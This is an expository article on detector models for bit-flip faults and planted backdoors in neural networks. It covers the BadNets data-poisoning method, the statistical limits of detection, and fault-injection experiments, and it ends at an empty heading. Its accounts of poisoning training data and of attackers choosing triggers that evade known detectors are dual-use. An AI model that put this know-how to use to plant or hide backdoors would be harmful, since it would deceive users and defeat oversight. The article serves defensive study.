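# Auxiliary detector models for faults and backdoors in neural networks: guarantees and limits

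## What a detector model is and what it decides

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many stored numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. Hardware faults can corrupt the weights by accident, or the person who trains or distributes the network can deliberately set them so that it misbehaves when it receives a secret signal. In either case, the network often keeps running and returns answers that look ordinary. An auxiliary detector is a second model, usually a small classifier, that engineers train to raise an alarm when the main network has gone wrong in one of these ways. The detector misses some corruption and flags some answers and networks that are sound. How far people can rely on it depends on how often it makes these errors and on whether the corruption came from chance or from an opponent.

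### How weights produce an answer

The usual toy example is a classifier for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used one with four layers of weights. Its input is the brightness of 28 × 28 pixels. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds some further stored numbers (biases), and passes each sum through a fixed non-linear function φ:

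a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

The results, a_i, are the layer's activations. The last layer produces ten raw scores, called logits, one per digit. The softmax function turns the logits into ten probabilities, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

This small network has about 281,000 weights and biases, based on the layer sizes that Gu and colleagues list. Training adjusts them all together so that the network classifies as many labelled example images correctly as possible. Their trained network classified 99.5% of digits correctly. Hardly any single weight has a meaning that a person could check by eye.

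### What a flipped bit does

A fault is an unintended change in a network's hardware, its stored weights or its computation. Memory holds each weight as a row of bits, and *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes how cosmic rays or alpha particles can flip one of them. A fault that changes bits without damaging the device is a soft error. JEDEC, the standards body for microelectronics, counts an error as soft if re-reading or rewriting the data corrects it. Hard errors, such as a memory cell stuck at zero, are permanent.

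The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. In a 16-bit format with one sign bit, five bits for the whole part of the number and ten for the fraction, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by about 0.001, while flipping the bit next to the sign changes it by 16. The second change is large in a network where most weights are smaller than 1.

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, show the effect on a digit classifier much like the one above, with an accuracy of 99.04%. They flipped one random bit in one random parameter and gave the network a handwritten 5, which it classified as a 7. The ten logits looked odd for a 7. When the undamaged network reads a real 7, the logit for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest, and the overall pattern still resembled that of a 5. A detector can pick up this mismatch between the logits and the answer. This is a single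 example, and many flips don't change the answer because later layers damp them out.

### What a planted backdoor does

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network. It appears only when its trigger, a chosen input pattern or condition, is present.

Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in their digit classifier. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of the image, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, and labeled each copy as the next digit up, so a 5 with the trigger was labeled 6. Then they retrained the same architecture on the original images and the copies together. Copying 10% of the training images was enough for the attack to succeed.

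The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, it gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99% of the time. A buyer who tests it on held-out images will not find the backdoor, because none of those images has the trigger. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe the attacker's two main goals as normal performance on benign inputs and a high success rate when the trigger appears.

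A soft error changes one or a few stored numbers and affects whichever inputs happen to depend on them. Backdoor training can change every weight in the network, but it affects only the inputs that the attacker selects.

### Three decisions

The term "detector" can refer to a model that does any of three different jobs. Published error rates can't be compared across these jobs, because each rate is a share of cases, and what counts as a case depends on the job.

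| Decision | One case | A bad case | What an alarm leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this output wrong because of a fault? | One run of the main network on one input, with its weights as they stand | A fault has changed the answer | Reload the weights and run again |
| Does this input carry a trigger? | One input | The input contains the trigger | Reject or clean the input |
| Does this model contain a backdoor? | One whole trained network | Someone planted a backdoor in it | Refuse the model, or prune or retrain it |

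If a laboratory runs 10,000 images through one network, a detector that judges inputs or outputs has 10,000 cases to decide, while a detector that judges models has only one. For a detector that judges outputs, a false-positive rate of 5% means 500 false alarms in 10,000 sound outputs. For a detector that judges models, it means rejecting one clean model in twenty, and measuring that rate requires training or collecting many separate networks.

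For fault detection, Cano-Páez and colleagues count a case as bad only when the altered weights produce a wrong label. If a bit has flipped but the label is still right, the case is good, and an alarm on it is a false alarm. Their detector therefore does not indicate whether the memory is intact. They also use only inputs that the undamaged network classifies correctly, so the experiment does not measure whether the detector would catch mistakes the main network makes when nothing is broken.

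### What the detector has to go on

The detectors with the least information receive only the label that the main network chose. *STEP* (2026), a method for finding backdoor attacks on audio networks, is one of these. The detector in *ArcGen* (2025) receives slightly more information, the probabilities for all the classes. Cano-Páez and colleagues use the logits. They argue that everything inside the network ends up compressed into the logits, and that using them lets the main network remain a black box.

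Internal activations give a detector more information than the model's output alone. *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a method for detecting soft errors that feeds the values of selected internal nodes to a small classifier. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) describes a method for language models that uses only the text they produce. Activations can also reveal backdoors. In a street-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. However, they already knew the trigger, which a defender usually does not.

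A defender with access to the weights can search them for anomalies or protect them, as *SANAI* (2026) does by hiding parity bits (check bits that expose a change) inside them. A trusted copy of the original weights is better still, because comparing the two sets reveals any difference. People who download models rarely have such a copy. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a user of a public repository who can neither inspect the training data nor compare the download with the original.

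A detector may also need clean data. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a trusted set of clean held-out samples a standard assumption in the literature. However, the method in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses no samples of any kind and queries only the network's head, its final part, for logits.

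Papers often reduce all this to "white-box" and "black-box", but they define the terms differently, so the same detector can fall into different categories. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if the defender can see weights and activations. Abad and colleagues also require access to the training data, and call it "grey-box" if the defender has only the weights.

A detector's training data depends on the decision it has to make. For faults, engineers can generate examples. Cano-Páez and colleagues flip a random bit in a random parameter, run an image through the damaged network, and record the logits and whether the answer was right. Half of their training examples are wrong answers from damaged networks, a quarter are right answers from damaged networks, and a quarter are right answers from the intact network. For main networks with ten classes, the training set has 172,000 examples,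 and the detector has ten inputs, five hidden layers and one output. It adds between 0.32% and 1.13% to the parameter count of those networks.

Input-level detectors learn from clean inputs, and sometimes also from triggered inputs that the defender has made. A trained model-level detector needs whole networks as examples, so the defender trains shadow models, some clean and some with deliberate backdoors. This takes a lot of compute, and Abad and colleagues doubt that it is realistic for large models. They found that backdoor defences commonly require auxiliary models.

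### Counting the outcomes

Most detectors give each case a score, say between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. Imagine that someone tries a detector on 100 bad cases and 100 good ones and gets these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Bad cases | Good cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 70 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8 | 22 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 70 |

To turn scores into decisions the user picks a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. With the threshold at 0.5 there are four possible outcomes:

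| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad cases | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives (misses) |
| 100 good cases | 8 false positives (false alarms) | 92 true negatives |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags, here 8 / (8 + 92) = 8%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how common bad cases are. The probability that a flagged case is bad does depend on this, and in practice bad cases rarely make up half the total, as they do in this table.

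Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad cases. At 0.8 the detector catches 70 bad cases and raises 2 false alarms, while at 0.2 it catches 98 and raises 30. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. If cases in the same band of the table count as ties, the total is 9,548 out of 10,000 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.955, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

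An AUC does not specify a threshold, so two detectors with nearly the same AUC can differ greatly in how many bad cases they catch when few false alarms are allowed. A second detector might give its highest scores to 5 of the good cases, followed by all 100 bad cases and then the other 95 good ones. Its AUC is 0.95, practically the same as before. But it raises five false alarms before it catches any bad cases, whereas the first detector catches 70 with only two false alarms.

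Published results show a milder version of this. Of the five main networks that Cano-Páez and colleagues tested, two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and MNASNet, have detectors with almost identical AUCs (0.9825 and 0.9816). At a threshold of 0.5, the ResNet-50 detector catches 92.31% of wrong answers with a false-positive rate of 3.79%. The MNASNet detector catches 94.18%, but its false-positive rate is 7.61%, about twice as high.

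The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do. Cano-Páez and colleagues argue that on an autonomous drone a miss could cause a crash, while a false alarm would only cause a reload, though they grant that reloads are also a burden on a constrained device. The CCED experiments fix the share of runs that the operator is willing to repeat, and then report how many errors the detector catches. Backdoor research has been less careful about clean models, and Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how their defence behaves on one.

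### Random faults and chosen attacks

Every rate in the previous section is an average over some set of cases. An average is a reasonable measure for hardware faults, because they follow a distribution that an engineer can sample from. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) specifies the distribution by giving each element of the network a fixed probability of corruption, independent of the others, and repeats the experiment with new random locations. With enough injections, the measured rate will be close to the true rate for that distribution.

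A detector's measured rate applies only to the distribution of faults used to measure it, and that distribution varies between experiments. *AFarePart* (2025) concentrates on flips in the least significant bits, where each flip does less harm, while other experiments flip any bit. Cano-Páez and colleagues made faults in biases 10% of their damaged cases because those faults are more dangerous, although biases are only 1% to 5% of the parameters. That is a sensible way to train a detector, but their figures describe a slightly different mix of faults from the one that uniform radiation would produce. These are ordinary engineering problems, and better data on real faults would fix them.

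A detection rate measured on randomly chosen triggers does not apply when an attacker chooses the trigger. A detector that catches 99 of 100 possible trigger designs has a 99% detection rate if the design is picked at random, but an attacker who knows the detector or can run a copy of it will use the remaining design every time, reducing the rate to zero. The detector must therefore be judged by its worst case over everything the attacker could build, which no number of random trials on known attacks can measure.

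The relevant distinction is between random faults and deliberate attacks, and bit flips can be either, whereas backdoors are deliberate. An attacker who can induce flips in memory can choose which bits to flip, and *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) lists an attack in which flipping about 13 weight bits reduces a network's accuracy to around 0%. Thirteen random flips would seldom do this. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) draws the distinction explicitly and limits its results to random hardware faults. It would be useful if more papers did the same.

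Security researchers try to find a defence's worst-case performance with adaptive attacks, which they design against that defence with full knowledge of how it works. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that in the related field of adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network with no backdoor), one group got past 10 detection methods and another past 13 defences. A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attack may still succeed. In Abad and colleagues' review, researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58% of the backdoor defences. For the others, the published detection rate is an average over attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

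## How a detector's own errors limit what it can assure

Even with no attacker and perfectly measured error rates, a detector's errors limit what a user can conclude from an alarm or its absence. These limits follow from basic probability and apply to both fault detectors and backdoor detectors.

### How many alarms are real

Let p be the base rate (the share of checked cases that are truly bad), T the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. As shares of all the cases checked:

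- missed bad cases: p(1 − T)
- alarms: pT + (1 − p)F

The share of alarms that are real is therefore pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose a detector flags 97% of bad cases (T = 0.97) and 1% of sound ones (F = 0.01), and one case in a thousand is bad (p = 0.001). In a million cases, 1,000 are bad, and the detector flags 970 of them and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 sound cases. About 9% of its 10,960 alarms are therefore real.

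When faults or backdoors are rare, most people greatly overestimate how likely an alarm is to be correct if the detector has a 97% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

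Here is the same detector, with T and F unchanged, at different base rates:

| Base rate | Alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are real | Missed bad cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 490,000 | 99% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 106,000 | 92% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 19,600 | 49% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,960 | 9% | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,096 | 1% | 3 |

A laboratory that tests on equal numbers of good and bad cases is in the top row. A user is probably much further down.

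The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a case is bad by T/F, which is 97 here, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 97:999. Raising T to 1 would hardly change this, but cutting F to 0.001 would make about half of the alarms real. This is why Axelsson called the false alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins in a computer system's logs. He imagined a small site that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, 66% of alarms are real. If detection falls to 70%, that share drops only to 58%, but if detection stays perfect and the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, it drops to about 2%.

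Detectors in practice still fall far short of those requirements. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100 for most machine-learning intrusion detectors, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than expected, and traces the excess to the base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are real) alongside the detection rate, computing the AUC only over false-positive rates that a user could tolerate, and discussing false positives in relation to the base rate.

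In the worked example, cases that pass the check are much less likely to be bad. Of the 989,040 cases that raise no alarm, 30 are bad, or about 1 in 33,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. But even if a detector never raised an alarm, 99.9% of the cases it passed would be sound, so the percentage of passed cases that are sound means little unless the base rate is reported with it.

Testing a detector does not reveal p. Engineers can estimate how often faults occur from error logs, but estimating how many models in a public repository are backdoored would require surveying it with detectors that make errors themselves. If a detector flags a share A of the models, then p = (A − F)/(T − F). In the example, A is 1.096%. If the false-positive rate F were actually 1.1% instead of 1%, the same alarms would be consistent with no backdoored models.

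### The ceiling on detection

A better detector could give more assurance, but how much it can improve depends on how much good and bad cases differ in the data it receives.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the detector's input in good cases, and P₁ the distribution in bad cases. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

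A detector with a fixed threshold splits everything it could receive into observations that raise an alarm and observations that don't. Call the first set A. Then T = P₁(A) and F = P₀(A), so

T − F = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV.

The proof assumes nothing about the detector's size, architecture or training data, so it applies to any detector, including one that decides partly at random. *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) gives the lemma needed for the random case: the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between two distributions by at most the TV between them. Here, the score is the detector's probability of raising an alarm.

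In the previous section's invented example, the four score bands, from the top, held 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the bad cases and 2%, 6%, 22% and 70% of the good ones. For distributions over a few categories, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0.68 + 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.68) = 0.82. The threshold of 0.5 gave T = 90% and F = 8%. This gap of 82 percentage points equals TV, so no other way of using the four bands can widen it.

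*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) writes the inequality as T ≤ F + TV, with T capped at 1, so every possible ROC curve lies on or below the line T = min(1, F + TV). The area under that line is ½ + TV − TV²/2, which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses as the best possible AUC. With TV = 0.5, the AUC could be as high as 0.875, but the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% could not exceed 51%. A detector with T = 0.97 and F = 0.01 is possible only if TV is at least 0.96.

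Discarding information cannot raise the ceiling. Suppose a detector receives only a summary of the data, such as the logits without the internal activations they came from. Any alarm rule based on the summary can also be applied to the full data by computing the summary first, and the full data usually allow other rules too. *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020) states this result as the data processing inequality, which holds even if the summary adds random noise. In the example, merging the two middle bands leaves 70, 28 and 2 bad cases against 2, 28 and 70 good ones, and TV falls from 0.82 to 0.68. Merging the top two bands with each other, and the bottom two likewise, leaves TV at 0.82, so a summary can leave the ceiling unchanged if it keeps the right distinctions.

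A detector can perform below its ceiling. With too few training examples, a classifier that takes thousands of activations as input can do worse than one that takes ten logits.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, applied the ceiling to model-level backdoor detection. They compare a detector that has the trained weights and some clean samples with three that have progressively more information. The first has the training data, the second also has the exact distribution of clean data, and the third also has the distribution of poisoned data. Each detector can do whatever the less informed ones can, because the weights are the output of training on the data. If clean and backdoored models are equally likely, even the best informed detector errs with probability at least ½ − ½TV, where TV is the total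 variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned training sets.

They also bound this distance by γN times the distance between a single clean example and a single poisoned one, where N is the number of training examples and γ is the fraction that the attacker replaces. With 1,000 examples, 1% of them replaced, and a distance of 0.02 per example, this distance is at most 0.2. Even a detector that knew both distributions exactly would then be wrong at least 40% of the time. The bound does not show whether such subtle poison could still plant a working backdoor, but the attacker chooses P₁, and Pichler and colleagues' impossibility theorem relies on that freedom.

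*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that if the distributions of good and bad cases differ even slightly, the best possible AUC rises towards 1 as the detector collects more independent samples. If the distributions are identical, more samples don't help. This may be the case when a defender queries a backdoored model only on inputs without the trigger.

### The best rule for a given false-positive rate

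A user who can afford a certain number of false alarms wants the highest T at that F. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the rule that achieves this. Write f₀(x) for the probability (or probability density) of an observation x in good cases and f₁(x) for the same quantity in bad cases. The rule is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > λ,

with λ set so that the false-positive rate equals the allowance. As Bates and Torres (2024), in *Modern Mathematical Statistics*, state it, no test with the same or a lower false-positive rate has a higher detection rate.

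Adding an observation x to the alarm set raises the false-alarm rate by f₀(x) and the detection rate by f₁(x). To detect as much as possible within a false-alarm limit, the user should therefore add observations in decreasing order of the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) until the limit is reached. In the four bands, the ratios are 35, 3.3, 0.36 and 0.03. With a limit of 2%, the user can flag the top band, for a detection rate of 70%. With a limit of 5%, the user can also flag a random half of the observations in the second band, which raises the detection rate to 80%. With a limit of 8%, the user can flag all of the top two bands and detect 90%.

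Bates and Torres use a detector that receives a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in good cases and 3 in bad ones. The likelihood ratio rises steadily with the number, so the best rule is to flag every case above a threshold. At a false-positive rate (F) of 5%, the threshold is about 1.64 and the true-positive rate (T) is about 91%. T falls to 75% at F = 1% and to 46% at F = 0.1%. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.87, which most people would call good separation, but at the low false-positive rates that rare events require, even the best possible detector misses more than half the bad cases.

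A threshold on a score is the best rule only when higher scores correspond to higher likelihood ratios. Training on labelled examples pushes a classifier's scores in that direction, but the f₁ it learns from is the distribution of bad cases in its training set. An engineer can make that distribution roughly match the real one for faults, but a defender doesn't know the real distribution for backdoors. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Xian, Wang and colleagues treat detecting triggered inputs as this same problem of maximizing the detection rate under a cap on false positives. They note that proving anything about the detection rate requires some assumption about the backdoor's distribution.

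### What a finite test proves

So far we have assumed that T and F are known exactly. In practice, they are estimated from a limited number of cases, and seeing no false alarms in a small test is only weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low.

Suppose a detector raises no alarm on n clean cases. If its true false-positive rate is F, the chance of that result is (1 − F)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of F at which this chance drops to 5%:

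F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a detector makes no errors on n test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is close to 3/n for large n. If the true rate were above that limit, a result with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Clean cases tested, with no false alarm | 95% upper limit on F |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

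The last row shows what is needed to demonstrate the false-alarm rate in Axelsson's example. Running a detector on 300,000 clean outputs takes an afternoon, but a detector that judges whole models has to be tested on clean networks, and even the 300 needed to show a rate below 1% are expensive to produce. The same formula applies to misses. If a detector catches all of 100 backdoored models, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its detection rate for models of that kind is at least 97%.

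Many backdoor defences (almost all, according to Pichler and colleagues) come with no results on clean models. For these defences, n is zero and the upper limit on F is 100%.

When a test does produce some false alarms, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin. The chance that the measured rate falls short of the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

t = √(ln 20 / 2n).

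For 1,000 held-out models, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin t of about 0.039 at 95% confidence. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 clean models, its measured rate is 1%, and the user can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4.9%. The margin is wide because it must hold for any true rate. An exact binomial calculation for the same result gives an upper limit of about 1.7%, so Hoeffding is a poor choice when the measured rate is near zero, although it also works for averages of scores, not just counts.

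Both calculations assume that the analyst fixed the detector and its threshold before looking at the test cases. An analyst who tries 20 thresholds on the same 1,000 models and keeps the best must divide the 5% risk among all 20, which widens the Hoeffding margin to about 5.5 points. The test cases must also be independent. Checkpoints from the same training run are not, so 1,000 checkpoints saved from ten runs provide an amount of evidence closer to that from ten models than from 1,000.

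Above all, the deployed cases must come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If they don't, the lemma about average scores shows that the deployed false-positive rate can exceed the tested one by up to the total variation distance between the two populations of clean cases. For example, if a test on 1,000 clean models gives an upper limit of 0.30% and the models that users download are at a distance of 0.05 from the tested population, the limit rises to 5.3%. Usually nobody knows this distance, and a bigger test on the same population doesn't shrink it. Xian and colleagues use conformal calibration to bound the false-positive rate, and they state that the bound holds if the clean validation inputs and the future clean inputs come from one distribution.

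A detector's measured error rates can easily leave out cases it will meet in use. The false-positive rates of Cano-Páez and colleagues, for instance, do not cover images that an undamaged network gets wrong. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, raised a similar objection to a set of promising results. The developers had training data very similar to the later evaluation data, so the low false alarm rates were not a sufficient test.

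The same inequality applies to detection rates, but an attacker can push the distance between the bad cases used in testing and those that occur in deployment towards 1, where the inequality guarantees nothing.

### Combining two detectors

A second detector can catch bad cases that the first one misses. Suppose each has a detection rate of T = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of F = 0.05, and a case is flagged if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss a bad case with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the pair's detection rate is 0.99. But the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, because either detector can raise a false alarm on a good case. Flagging a case only when both raise an alarm lowers the false-alarm rate, but also the detection rate.

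| Rule | T | F | Share of alarms that are real at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.8% |
| Either, independent errors | 0.99 | 0.0975 | 1.0% |
| Either, identical misses, independent false alarms | 0.90 | 0.0975 | 0.9% |
| Both, independent errors | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 24% |

The third row is the most worrying. If both detectors miss the same cases, the second adds false alarms but no detections. If the second misses half of what the first misses, T is 0.95. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between identical misses and independence, because two detectors trained on the same known attacks, or reading the same logits, tend to miss the same cases. An attacker who can test a backdoor against both detectors will look for a design that neither catches.

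The total variation ceiling also applies to pairs, because two detectors that receive the same data form one larger detector of that data. The independent "either" pair has T − F = 0.8925, so it can exist only if TV is at least 0.8925. If TV were 0.85, each detector alone would be at the ceiling, and their errors could not be independent in this way. A second detector can have a higher ceiling if it receives different information, such as activations when the first receives only logits.

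Axelsson listed combining detectors among the open questions for intrusion detection, and asked how one could be sure that a combination does not lower overall security. Finding out requires measuring T and F for the pair as a unit, on cases that neither detector has seen. Multiplying their separate miss rates assumes, without testing it, that the detectors' misses are independent.

### What a wrong alarm costs

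Let a miss cost c_M and a false alarm c_F. The average cost per case is p(1 − T)c_M + (1 − p)F·c_F, and Bates and Torres show that the rule with the lowest cost raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(1 − p)c_F / (p·c_M).

In their example with the two normal distributions, if one case in 1,000 is bad and misses are as harmful as false alarms, the best threshold is about 3.8. The detector then catches only 21% of bad cases, and about three quarters of its alarms are real. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold drops to 1.5. The detector now catches 93% of bad cases, but under 2% of its alarms are real. Each threshold is the best for the harms assumed, so a low share of real alarms isn't in itself a defect.

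Frequent false alarms are tolerable when the system responds to an alarm by rerunning the inference. The ResNet-50 detector of Cano-Páez and colleagues has a false-positive rate of 3.79%. If faults corrupt one answer in a million, a million runs produce about 37,900 false alarms and, on average, less than one real one, so more than 99.99% of alarms are false. Rerunning after each alarm still adds only about 4% more computation plus the time to reload the weights, which can go unnoticed. The designer does need a rule for stopping, because an intact network will normally give the same logits on the second run and set off the same alarm. The system should therefore accept an answer that is unchanged after a reload.

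False alarms do more harm when a person has to deal with them. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and other plants, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that use waiting times to decide how to respond.

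A false alarm does more harm when it leads the user to reject the model. Pichler and colleagues point out that few users can afford to train a modern network from scratch, so a user who rejects a clean download may have no equivalent to replace it with, and its developer comes under suspicion without cause. At the rates in the first worked example, screening rejects about ten clean models for every backdoored one it catches. Rejecting every flagged model therefore makes sense only if deploying one backdoored model would do more than ten times the harm of losing a clean one. That may well be true of a model that steers vehicles, but is less likely for one that sorts holiday photographs. For cases in between, a buyer can send the flagged models, about 1.1% of the total, to a slower and more expensive check, but any backdoored model that the second check clears will go into use.

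## Fault-injection experiments with learned error detectors

Real soft errors are too rare to train a detector on, so engineers inject errors artificially. The detector error rates they measure depend on which bits they flip, which inputs they run and how they count alarms.

### Making the training set

The procedure varies little between experiments:

1. Run the inputs through the intact network. Store its answers and the signals the detector will receive, such as softmax values, logits or activations.
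2. Pick a parameter and a bit at random, and flip the bit.
3. Run the inputs again and store the same signals.
4. Label a run as an error if the flip changed the answer, and as sound if it did not.
5. Restore the parameter and repeat with new flips until there are enough errors.
6. Train a classifier on most of the records and test it on the rest.

The fifth step takes many attempts, because most flips change nothing. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) found that random memory faults typically changed an image network's result in only 1–3% of runs. Cano-Páez and colleagues made about 825,000 flips per class in the weights of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, to collect 10,000 wrong answers per class. If they stopped once they had that many, roughly one flip in 80 caused a wrong answer.

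Researchers increase the proportion of harmful faults in the data. Geissler and colleagues ran extra injections into the bits most likely to cause damage, and Cano-Páez and colleagues set the share of errors at one half.

The number format also affects how much harm a bit flip does. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction. In the 32-bit version, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸. Zhu, Conde and colleagues (2024), in *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models*, found that flips noticeably harmed one language model only when they hit the top five exponent bits, and another only when they hit the top bit. Cano-Páez and colleagues convert each weight to a 16-bit fixed-point format before the flip, so a single flip changes it by at most 32. The resulting errors are milder and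 probably harder to detect, and a detector trained on one kind of error has not learned to recognize the other.

### CCED: a random forest on softmax values

*Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems* describes an early detector of this type, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) with all settings at the software's defaults. Its inputs are the softmax values from which the main network picks its answer.

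The two main networks were CLIP and BERT. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class and choosing the closest. The experimenters tested it with two image encoders, RN50 and the larger ViT-L/14, on three collections of photographs. BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, either assigned one of six emotions to a sentence or located the answer to a question in a passage. For CLIP, each dataset had 10,000 runs in which a flip changed the answer and 10,000 runs without a fault. For BERT, there were 2,000 of each.

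With the threshold set so that the system repeats 10% of sound runs for nothing, the detector caught these shares of the errors:

| Main network | Task | Accuracy of the main network | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 95.29% | 99.6% |
| CLIP-ViT | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 73.28% | 98.7% |
| CLIP-ViT | mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 84.36% | 95.3% |
| CLIP-RN50 | CIFAR-10 | 68.69% | 95.4% |
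| CLIP-RN50 | CIFAR-100 | 38.99% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-RN50 | mini-ImageNet | 68.13% | 67.8% |
| BERT | Emotions | 92.10% | 99.3% |
| BERT | Question answering | 70.39% | 99.3% |

On every image dataset, the detector does worse with the weaker encoder. A good main network usually gives one class a high softmax value and the others very low ones, while damage tends to make the values noisier and more spread out. A weak main network often produces noisy values even when undamaged, so the distributions of good and bad cases overlap more and the best achievable detection rate falls. For CLIP-RN50 on mini-ImageNet, doubling the allowance from 10% to 20% of runs raises detection only to 76.3%.

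The main network's accuracy is only a rough guide to this overlap, though, so an engineer can't use accuracy alone to predict how well a detector will work. CLIP-RN50 is about equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and mini-ImageNet, but its detector catches 95.4% of errors on one and 67.8% on the other. BERT gets three questions in ten wrong, and its detector still catches nearly every error.

The experimenters set each threshold on the test set so that the allowed share of clean runs raised an alarm, then measured detection on the same set. A threshold that gives a 10% false-alarm rate on one sample will give a slightly different rate on the next. If the test set had 2,000 clean runs, the true rate would usually be between 8.7% and 11.3%, so chance has little effect. A bigger problem is that the experiment includes no fresh clean data to check the rate on.

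*TrainSDC* (2026), which presents a method for catching faults during language-model training, handles this better. It set a threshold using 200 clean training steps, then counted false alarms in separate clean runs of two models and found one in 1,628 steps. If the steps were independent, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate would be about 0.29%, but neighbouring steps in a run are unlikely to be fully independent.

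### ESupNNet: relations between classes

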